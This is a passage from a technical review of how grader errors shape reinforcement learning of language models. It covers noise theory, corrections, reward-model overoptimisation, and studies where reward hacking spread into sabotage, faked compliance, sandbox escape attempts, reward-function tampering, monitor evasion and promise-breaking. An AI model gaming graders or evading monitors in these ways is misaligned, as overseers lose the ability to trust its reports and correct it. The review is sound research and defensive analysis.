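| False-pass rate 0.2, false-fail rate 0.1 | 0.7 | +0.49 | −0.21 |
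| False-pass rate 0.6, false-fail rate 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.07 | +0.03 |

With J at 0.7, the model still moves towards right answers, but each step is smaller. At J = 0, right and wrong answers have the same average advantage, so the updates have no consistent direction. With J at −0.1, the grader passes 60% of wrong answers and only 50% of right ones, so training slowly favours the wrong ones, and more training makes the model worse.

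### Dividing by the spread of the group

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives rare verdicts more weight. A lone pass among eight attempts has an advantage of about 2.6, while a pass in a group that splits four to four has an advantage of 1. In large groups, the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers becomes J/σ, where σ is √(q(1 − q)) and q is the share of attempts that pass. Dividing by σ cannot change the sign of the gap, but it changes how much harm the errors do.

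For the grader with J = 0.7 and a model that succeeds 30% of the time, the gap is about 65% of what a perfect grader would give, close to the 70% from the simpler formula. On tasks where the model succeeds only 5% of the time, it is about 36%, because false passes far outnumber the rare successes that would stand out under a perfect grader. The loss on these tasks is smaller in groups of eight, where the gap is about 58% of what a perfect grader would give, because many of those groups contain no success for even a perfect grader to reward.

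False passes also produce updates on tasks that the model cannot solve. A perfect grader would fail all eight attempts in a group, so the group would produce no update. With a false-pass rate of 20%, there is an 83% chance that at least one wrong answer passes, and the update then makes that answer more likely. These updates tend to cancel out when the errors are random, but they still add noise to training.

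### Slower learning or a worse result

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether grader errors only slow training or also change where it ends. They model each task as a bandit, a standard mathematical problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and adjusts to the rewards. The options here are the model's recurring ways of answering, some right and some wrong. If b is the total probability of a wrong answer and η is the learning rate, the simplest version of the model gives

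rate of change of b = −η · (J/σ) · [b(1 − b)]²

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines which way b moves. It falls towards 0 when J is positive, rises towards 1 when J is negative, and has no systematic movement when J = 0. The squared term makes learning slow when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong. It also prevents training from starting at b = 1, because a model that never produces a right answer gives the grader no right answers to reward.

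In this model, two graders with different positive values of J lead to the same final accuracy, but at different speeds. Rad and colleagues tested this prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. Tests supplied the true verdicts, and the researchers flipped some of those verdicts at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 updates, with eight attempts per problem. The table shows first-attempt accuracy on 594 separate problems, on which the untrained model scored about 12.8%.

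| J | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

Training switched from improving the model to making it worse where the theory predicted. With J at 0.7, the model gained about 73% as much as it did with perfect verdicts over the same number of updates. At −0.1, it lost nearly all its ability, a larger drop than such a small negative value might suggest. One possible reason, according to Rad and colleagues, is that a worsening model may write answers that exceed the length limit. The training software gives these no reward, which adds false fails and lowers J further.

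The runs stopped after 1,410 updates with the scores still apart, so they do not show that a noisy grader eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one. In theory, the scores might never meet if training includes a KL penalty, which many systems use to pull the model back towards its starting behaviour. The model then settles where this pull balances the learning signal, so a weaker signal leaves it with more wrong answers however long it trains. The experiments did not use this penalty.

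#### Which error costs more

In the two settings with J = 0.3, false passes did more damage than false fails. Rad and colleagues present this as support for their theory, but they predict the opposite for the end of training, when the error rate should fall faster if there are no false fails. The result fits their formula better at the start of training. With groups of eight, a model that succeeds 12.8% of the time has a learning signal about a quarter larger with the false fails than with the false passes. If two graders have equal J, and one makes only false passes and the other only false fails, the one with false fails gives the larger signal when the model succeeds less than half the time, and the one with false passes gives the larger signal when it succeeds more than half the time.

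An operator therefore has some reason to prefer a strict grader while training an agent on hard tasks, and less reason once the agent succeeds on most of them. This conclusion rests on a simple model and one pair of settings. Gupta and Joshi list the choice between high precision and high J as an open disagreement in the research they surveyed.

#### Where other experiments agree and conflict

Gupta and Joshi found broad support for the claim that random errors mostly delay learning. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. The same grader error rates can therefore affect different models very differently.

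El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points from random flips. They trained for a fixed time, with a KL penalty and without clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can change the model. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy run's score by about six points. Gupta and Joshi conclude that these results need not contradict the theory, since a fixed budget and a KL penalty can both turn a delay in learning into a permanent loss. The difference between slower learning and a worse model may not matter much to an operator with a limited budget.

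Researchers disagreed more sharply about how much harm grading errors do. Some called imperfect graders good enough, while Zhu and Kang called noisy data destructive. Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement to the kind of error. Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers, so the grader rewarded mistakes the model was already inclined to make. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

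### Errors that hit one attempt or the whole group

GRPO compares attempts within a group, so the distribution of errors among those attempts also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared several error patterns while training models on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. In one pattern, they inverted all the verdicts in a group together with some probability, and in another they inverted the verdicts on individual attempts.

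When every verdict in 10% of groups was inverted, the best score fell by 0.9 percentage points for Qwen3 8B and 0.5 for GLM4 9B. When the verdicts on 10% of individual attempts were inverted instead, the scores fell by 3.6 and 3.9 points, although the share of wrong verdicts was the same. Some of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

Inverting every verdict in a group reverses the sign of each advantage but not its size. If this happens to each group with probability f, an attempt's advantage is on average (1 − 2f) times its clean value, and the groups that aren't inverted remain fully correct. Inverting the verdict on a single attempt marks a wrong answer as right or a right answer as wrong. It also changes the group's average and standard deviation, which changes the advantages of attempts that the grader judged correctly.

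Qwen3 8B's average score in two late evaluations stayed within one point of its score with clean training when the researchers inverted up to 20% of groups, and within about two points at 30%. At 40% it dropped substantially. The small differences are uncertain because there were only 90 validation problems. At 20%, the confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The researchers also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the experiments do not cover graders that make the same mistake every time, such as a test suite with a missing case.

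### Correcting for known error rates

If the operator knows the error rates, the training system can adjust for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, developed two ways to do this. Their backward correction replaces each reward r with

(r − FPR) / J

With a false-pass rate of 0.1 and a false-fail rate of 0.2, J is 0.7, so a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. Right answers pass 80% of the time and average a corrected reward of 1, while wrong answers pass 10% of the time and average 0. The correction restores the true reward on average, but it requires knowing both error rates, and dividing by a small J greatly magnifies random variation.

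The forward correction needs only the false-fail rate. It weights each pass by that rate and each fail by the rate minus 1, which here gives 0.2 and −0.8. Right answers then have an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, while wrong answers average 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. On average, the update does not directly change the probability of right answers, but it makes wrong ones less probable. Since the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, right answers gain what the wrong ones lose.

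A developer can easily make the backward correction useless by applying it before GRPO normalises the rewards. The correction shifts and rescales all the rewards in the same way, and GRPO's subtraction and division undo that. Cai and colleagues therefore pass the corrected values directly to the update.

With artificial errors at these rates, models trained with either correction did better than models trained on the uncorrected verdicts and came close to models trained on clean verdicts. The researchers also tested both corrections with deliberately wrong estimates of the error rates. Performance changed little with the forward correction but fell with the backward correction when the estimates were too high.

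#### Estimating false fails through appeals

Real error rates are unknown and change during training, so Cai and colleagues added an appeals mechanism. A rule-based checker grades every answer, and a small language model rechecks a random sample of the rejected ones. Suppose the checker passes 400 of 1,000 answers and the second model rechecks 60 of the 600 rejections. If it overturns 12 of them, or 20%, the system estimates that 120 of the 600 rejections are false fails, which gives a false-fail rate of 120/(400 + 120), or 23%. The system keeps a running average of this rate as the model being trained changes. The estimate assumes that the checker's passes are all correct and that the second model is right when it overturns a rejection.

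The next table gives average first-attempt accuracy (per cent) on six mathematics benchmarks. "Appeals" means that successful appeals changed the reward directly. In the last column, the system used successful appeals to estimate the false-fail rate for the forward correction.

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | LLM judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
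| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over training with the checker alone. Three of the four models scored lower when the second model's opinions were used to change the rewards directly, perhaps because the second model also overturned some correct rejections. Its opinions were apparently more useful as a measurement than as verdicts. Every model scored lower after training on an LLM judge than after training on the checker, and the Llama model scored lower than it had before training.

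These corrections do not fix every kind of error. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on the wrong reference answers taken from a model's own mistakes, even when the researchers gave the correction the true error rates.

### When random verdicts raise the score

A grader that passes answers by tossing a coin has J = 0, and a model should learn nothing from it. In 2025, however, Shao and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a widely used set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Training it on true verdicts raised accuracy by 29.1 points. According to Gupta and Joshi, models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on a newer set of competition problems.

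Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to clipping, which limits how much a word's probability can change in one round of updates. With a typical limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. This model tended to solve problems by writing code, which happened to work well.

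Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that clipping helped the model retrieve memorised answers. Random rewards did not meaningfully improve its performance on newly generated ten-step calculations, which it could not have memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of the same memorisation in Qwen3-8B, but not in the Llama or OLMo models. On a less contaminated benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved slightly on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

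The cause is still debated. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes further experiments in which random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm, and Gupta and Joshi report a third explanation, based on the model's initial strength. Whatever the cause, a score that rises during training does not prove that the grader is good. An operator can check by repeating a short training run with random verdicts. If the score rises almost as much, most of the gain did not come from the grader. Gupta and Joshi also recommend using models from more than one family and test questions written after the models' training data was collected.

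### Long tasks with one verdict at the end

An answer to a mathematics problem may take a few hundred words, but an agent repairing software can take dozens of actions before a test runs. GRPO normally applies one advantage to everything the model wrote in an attempt. Even a correct pass therefore reinforces any mistaken steps and useless searches in the attempt, and a fail makes its good actions less likely too.

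Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the result. The agent then succeeds on only 12% of its runs, but a failed run still contains nearly 18 correct steps on average. If a grader passes 20% of failed runs and rejects 10% of successful ones, only 38% of the runs it accepts are successful. Training on the accepted runs still reinforces mostly correct steps, but it also reinforces the mistakes in the failed runs among them.

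The system can separate good steps from bad ones only by comparing many runs. Suppose an action lowers the chance of success from 60% to 40%. Under a perfect grader, runs with that action pass 20 percentage points less often than runs without it. With J = 0.7, the difference is 14 points, and detecting it takes about twice as many runs, because the number needed grows roughly with 1/J². In a long task, most actions make a much smaller difference, so the same grader errors are harder to average out. Grading each step separately would assign credit more precisely, but it adds a new chance of grader error at every step.

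The best evidence from multi-step agents comes from *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), which trained reward models to read a software agent's whole run and estimate the probability that it had fixed the problem. Two early versions were almost equally good at choosing the best of several runs, raising the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When the researchers used them as rewards, training was steady with one but became unstable and collapsed with the other.

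Choosing the best run only requires the highest score to be right, whereas training uses the scores of all the runs. The reward model that failed had an AUC 0.095 lower, so it was worse overall at separating successful runs from failed ones. It was also poorly calibrated, so its scores did not match the actual chance of success. It gave some failed runs high scores and some successful runs low ones. Subtracting the group average does not remove these errors, as it would if the model had inflated every score by the same amount.

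In a later comparison, Shum and colleagues trained agents with different rewards and tested them on four further sets of tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and good reward model | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Good reward model only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
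| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

An operator should therefore not choose a grader for training only because it picks good runs from a list. The experiment does not test the theory of J, however, because the researchers did not control the reward models' natural errors, and the models differed in more than one respect.

Most of the evidence comes from short mathematics and coding tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and few use models with more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi state that no training studies of graders for agents exist yet, but *SWE-RM* is an exception, and *Gaia2* (2026) describes another, in which an agent learned to insert complicated code into its actions until an LLM judge wrongly passed them. Nobody has shown that an agent working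 for hours tolerates the same grader error rates.

### The assumption behind the reassuring result

The derivation of J assumes that all wrong answers have the same false-pass rate and all right answers the same false-fail rate, regardless of how the model produced them. Suppose that 5% of wrong answers have a form that the grader passes 95% of the time, and that it passes 16% of the other wrong answers. The overall false-pass rate is still about 0.2, and with a false-fail rate of 0.1, J is still 0.7. For a model that succeeds 30% of the time, right answers have an average advantage of 0.49, but wrong answers in the favoured form have 0.54. Training reinforces these wrong answers more than it reinforces right ones, and as they become more common, the false-pass rate rises.

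Cai and colleagues tested a milder departure from the assumption. They kept the false-pass rate at 0.2 but set the false-fail rate to 0.05 for some answer formats and 0.45 for others, so J was 0.75 or 0.35, both well above zero. After Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on these verdicts, its average score on the six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the forward correction, it rose to 31.9% instead, even though the correction treats the false-fail rate as constant.

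## Recognising and limiting training that exploits a grader's faults

If a grader scores one kind of wrong answer higher than correct work, that kind of answer may be too rare at first to affect the measured error rates much. It can still do more lasting damage than frequent random errors, because training keeps making it more common.

### How a rare fault overtakes correct work

Suppose half of a model's attempts at a task are correct, and the grader passes 90% of these. Another 49% contain ordinary mistakes, and the grader passes 20% of them. The last 1% use a faulty strategy, such as hiding an error instead of fixing it, and the grader passes 95% of these.

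In a simple model of training, a strategy's share x grows when its pass rate is above the average for all attempts and shrinks when it is below:

rate of change of x = x · (pass rate − average pass rate)

The average affects every strategy equally, so the ratio between two shares depends only on the difference in their pass rates, Δ. Over time t, the ratio changes by a factor of e^(Δ·t). The time units are arbitrary, because the learning rate determines how many updates each unit takes.

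The pass rate of ordinary mistakes is 0.7 lower than that of correct work, so their share falls to 1% of the correct share when 0.98 · e^(−0.7t) = 0.01, at t ≈ 6.5. The faulty strategy's pass rate is only 0.05 higher than that of correct work, so its share doesn't equal the correct share until 0.02 · e^(0.05t) = 1, at t ≈ 78.

| Time | Correct work | Ordinary mistakes | Faulty strategy | All attempts that pass | J |
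|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 56% | 0.69 |
| 6.5 | 96% | 1% | 3% | 89% | 0.15 |
| 40 | 87% | 0% | 13% | 91% | −0.05 |
| 78 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 92% | −0.05 |
| 120 | 11% | 0% | 89% | 94% | −0.05 |

Training looks finished at 6.5, when the pass rate has levelled off near 89%. An operator who stops there has a model that is right 96% of the time. Training further for a few more points keeps raising the pass rate, but half of the model's work, and later most of it, becomes wrong.

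The grader treats each strategy the same way throughout, but its J falls because training removes only the mistakes the grader catches. J reaches zero at about 8.7, when the share of correct work peaks at just under 97%. Measured before training, J would have been 0.69, with no sign that it would fall.

If the faulty strategy starts out rarer, it only takes longer to overtake correct work. With a starting share of 0.1% instead of 1%, it would do so at about step 124 instead of step 78. Its pass rate matters more, because a strategy that passes less often than correct work never overtakes it. An operator can therefore remove the faulty strategy's advantage either by repairing the fault or by making the grader reject less correct work. If the grader accepted 96% of correct work, the faulty strategy would slowly become rarer relative to correct work, even at a pass rate of 95%.

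Real training differs from this model. An agent has to try a strategy before training can reinforce it, and a strategy that appears once in a million attempts will probably not turn up in 80,000. A training run may also end long before a small advantage has any visible effect. But one trick may work on many tasks that each need a different correct solution, which gives the agent more chances to learn it.

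### Pushing a reward model too far

A reward model's faults are harder to list than those of a test suite, which may have one fault that an engineer can find and repair. The patterns a reward model has learned can also become less reliable signs of quality as training changes the agent's outputs.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured when more optimisation starts to do harm. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the gold reward, as true quality. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept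 rising.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain R in gold reward closely follows one of two formulas:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and the proxy's faults reduce the gain sooner when β is larger. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, so the decline is more gradual.

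Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons led to higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

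Random noise in the scores could not by itself explain the decline. If a proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, a fixed fraction of a point in true quality, or half a point if quality and noise have equal variance. True quality therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it doesn't fall. For it to fall, the proxy's errors must follow some other pattern, such as being larger for outputs with very high scores.

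*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, with quality measured by GPT-4's comparisons. Correcting for a preference for long answers did not solve overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the safe amount of optimisation as dependent on how many comparisons were used to train the proxy reward model. An operator who replaces a reward model with one trained on fewer comparisons should therefore not assume the old stopping point is still safe.

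The proxy score rises both before and after the quality of the outputs peaks, so an operator can't use it to find the peak. The operator has to grade outputs from successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model) with a more reliable method, such as human review of a small sample, and stop training when those results get worse.

### Graders that learn from their own verdicts

Gao and colleagues kept each proxy fixed in their experiments while the language model changed. A developer may also want to update the grader on the agent's newest work, and the easiest labels to get for that work are the grader's own past verdicts. The three-strategy example shows what such an update can and cannot correct.

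Suppose the new grader learns the average of the old verdicts for each strategy. It scores correct work at 0.90, ordinary mistakes at 0.20 and the faulty strategy at 0.95. The random variation has gone, but the faulty strategy still has the highest score.

If the new grader instead learns the most common verdict for each strategy, it passes all correct work and every use of the faulty strategy, and rejects all ordinary mistakes. On the model's original mix of attempts, its J rises from 0.69 to 0.98. An operator would see this as a great improvement, even though the grader can no longer reject the faulty strategy. Because the strategy has lost its advantage over correct work, training would stop spreading it at the expense of correct work but would not remove it.

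Labels from outside the loop can correct this. Suppose people correctly label a random fraction of the work used for the update. The grader that learns averages scores correct work above the faulty strategy once people label about 5% of the work. The grader that learns the most common verdict starts to reject the strategy only when they label more than 47%. Both figures assume that the grader can distinguish the faulty strategy from correct work. If it can't, the corrections also lower its scores for correct work.

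### How far a habit of cheating spreads

A model that learns to exploit one test suite may have learned a single trick, or it may have become more willing to cheat in general. Early evidence for the broader effect was limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. In a new setting, some models then altered their own reward function without being trained to, though in fewer than 1% of attempts. Further training against the simpler forms of gaming did not eliminate this behaviour. The review rates the evidence on reward hacking as consistent but weak.

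#### Anthropic's study of November 2025

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much broader effect. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from the company's real training process. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat and also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to follow safety rules. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it deliberately produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for such spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct.

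Two groups have tried to reproduce the result with open models. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute reported on four models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They told the models about the faults either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, which are invented articles and papers added to the training text. As a control, they repeated the training with the faults disabled.

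The models learned to cheat in most settings, but broader misconduct was inconsistent. The most misaligned models that received hints in the prompt had overall misalignment scores of 4.0% to 6.4%, and those that learned to cheat from documents scored 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of the increase came from one scenario in which the model can frame a colleague for wrongdoing. One model did so in 65% of trials but scored no more than 5.5% on the three other tests reported for it.

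The graders that measured misalignment had faults too. Golechha and colleagues found that the original graders sometimes counted garbled text, confusion or philosophical discussion as misconduct. They used a stricter grader instead, so their scores are not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints about how to get past them. Honest solutions could rarely pass, so cheating had a very large advantage. By the end of a 24-update run, the models that learned to cheat did so in nearly all attempts. Misalignment rose with cheating, but it did not rise in models that never learned to cheat or in those trained on a repaired version of the same environment. With five runs per condition, the result is less likely to depend on one unusual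 run, but it comes from a single model and a small set of tasks.

#### Anthropic's study of August 2026

Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic later tested what the company's own faulty training tasks could teach a model. They used 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026). In simulations, the model trained on them tried to escape its isolated test system, attack other infrastructure, change its reward function and avoid monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved similarly.

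However, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model was no worse than an ordinary Claude Opus on safety tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and rejected attempts to persuade it to escape. But researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that a grader would score the result and making that grader visible in the environment.

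The two Anthropic studies have some similar results, although they seem to disagree. In the earlier one, further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but it continued to misbehave in programming tasks. Ordinary safety training may therefore confine misbehaviour to certain situations instead of removing it. The studies used different models, training tasks and tests, so comparing them cannot establish why their results differ. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the later model may have treated cheating as part of passing its training, and so did not come to see itself as generally malicious.

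A persistent agent that misbehaves only under grading may still misbehave often, because a grader scores its work on task after task and the agent can often see the tests or the scoring messages. A safety check based on ordinary conversation could miss this misbehaviour. Operators should test the agent with a visible grader, including on tasks it can pass only by cheating.

Anthropic published the result after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* notes that the company did not present reward hacking as a confirmed cause. In July 2026, OpenAI agents also broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI pointed to its reinforcement learning environments as a source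 of the problem, but only in general terms, without tying the break-in to any particular training error.

### Whether a model works for the user or the grader

A model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as one that tries to do the task, as long as the grader rewards good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader and observing whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

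Two copies of the same model were trained on synthetic documents with opposite claims. One set said that the grader preferred a particular programming style and users preferred the alternative, while the other set reversed these preferences. Neither set described how AI models respond to the preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If the model follows the grader, each copy will lean more than the other towards the style that its own documents say the grader prefers.

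The opposing preferences were necessary because, in early trials, a model that read only what the grader wanted could infer that users wanted the same thing. It might then follow the grader's preference in order to help the user. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and in most cases it identified the right party. The main exception was a model trained to please users, which still favoured the grader on three of four evaluations.

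They then applied the method to four checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3 model, none of which had received safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, later checkpoints increasingly favoured the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional European law. Preferences among the other three changed less, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents of any kind.

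In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after reading documents in which the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When the documents reversed those preferences, it broke the promise only 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Another test, which involved falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

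Training that rewarded cheating had the same effect in models from another organisation, Redwood Research. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so the models seem to have learned a more general tendency to do what the grader rewards.

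*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a related pattern in programming tasks, where visible cheating appeared only in models that had also learned to predict what the evaluator would accept. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in a model's sensitivity to the grader could warn developers of reward hacking during training, but they have not yet shown that this works. Their evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the method needed a lot of adjustment to give reliable results.

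### Signs that appear during training

While training Mythos Preview in February 2026, Anthropic noticed some warning signs without a specialised test. The model was writing comments to a supposed reviewer, even in tasks that had none. It had also learned to add many caveats because a reward meant to encourage honesty gave it higher scores for them. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the environment before continuing.

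By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it paused changes for about a month and reviewed every environment. More than 10% had faults, including opportunities for reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors. Automated alerts had already identified some of these problems, but human reviewers had dismissed the alerts as false alarms. An operator with a large collection of tasks therefore needs to check a sample of dismissed alerts as well as the confirmed ones.

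Monitoring the model's written reasoning also catches some cases. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit justification. A monitor that looks only for such statements would miss the other 28%. It might miss more as training continues, because a model can learn to cheat without writing about it.

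The clearest sign that training is exploiting a grader's faults is a growing gap between the grader's pass rate and the results of an independent check. In the three-strategy example, this gap is small when training appears finished. An operator who checked 100 accepted attempts at that point would find about three that used the faulty strategy, and might accept them as noise. By time 40, the operator would find about 13 in 100. The operator needs to repeat the check as training continues and look at how the accepted mistakes were made, because several mistakes with the same cause are a better warning than the number of mistakes alone.

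### Remedies applied during training

Repairing the environment has the strongest support, because it removes the reward for cheating. In experiments by Jose and Stastny, models trained on the repaired tasks did not learn to cheat or become more misaligned. But a repair only covers faults that someone has found. It also makes sense for an operator to return to a checkpoint from before the cheating began, as Anthropic did in February, before resuming training on repaired tasks. Otherwise the model keeps the habit and may try cheating on other tasks.

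#### Changing how the prompt describes the task

In another approach, inoculation prompting, developers leave the grader's fault in place but tell the model in the training prompt that exploiting it is acceptable in this exercise. This is meant to make the model less likely to connect cheating with deception or sabotage. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that such prompts greatly reduced broader misconduct, while prompts that strictly prohibited cheating increased it.

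Attempts to reproduce this have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny found that models trained with these prompts were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit when they trained one small model with six different prompts. They ran each prompt only once, so their evidence against the method is weaker than the evidence for it, which comes from five runs per condition.

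Even where inoculation works, the agent still learns to cheat by returning bad solutions that pass the tests, though it may be less likely to sabotage other work. The method is therefore a backup for faults that nobody has found yet, and known faults still need to be repaired.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give a model the same idea before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favourably and defended this view in debates. But its stated view was a poor predictor of how training would change it. After it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents.

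#### Penalties and additional training

A KL penalty restrains good changes as well as bad ones. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping training early. The model moved less far from its starting point, but its true quality at a given distance was no better. They warned that other settings might give different results.

In experiments by Golechha and colleagues, most models still learned to cheat despite a KL penalty. In two pairs of runs, the run with the higher penalty also showed more misleading reasoning, in which the model wrote as if it were solving the problem and then submitted a cheat. The researchers did not repeat these runs enough to establish the cause. If the effect is real, a KL penalty may make a reasoning monitor less useful.

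Training on examples of good conduct may help more broadly. OpenAI mixed a small amount of data on qualities such as truthfulness and openness about reasoning into its usual reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports improvement on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which included tests of reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests of reward hacking. These are OpenAI's own results, and they do not show whether the improvement would last through long training on a faulty grader.

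Instructions added after training seem less effective. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) concludes that safety reminders in the prompt give only superficial protection when agents change their own behaviour over time. Reminders are easy to add, but an operator should not rely on them to contain behaviour that training has already reinforced.

### Whether newer models cheat less

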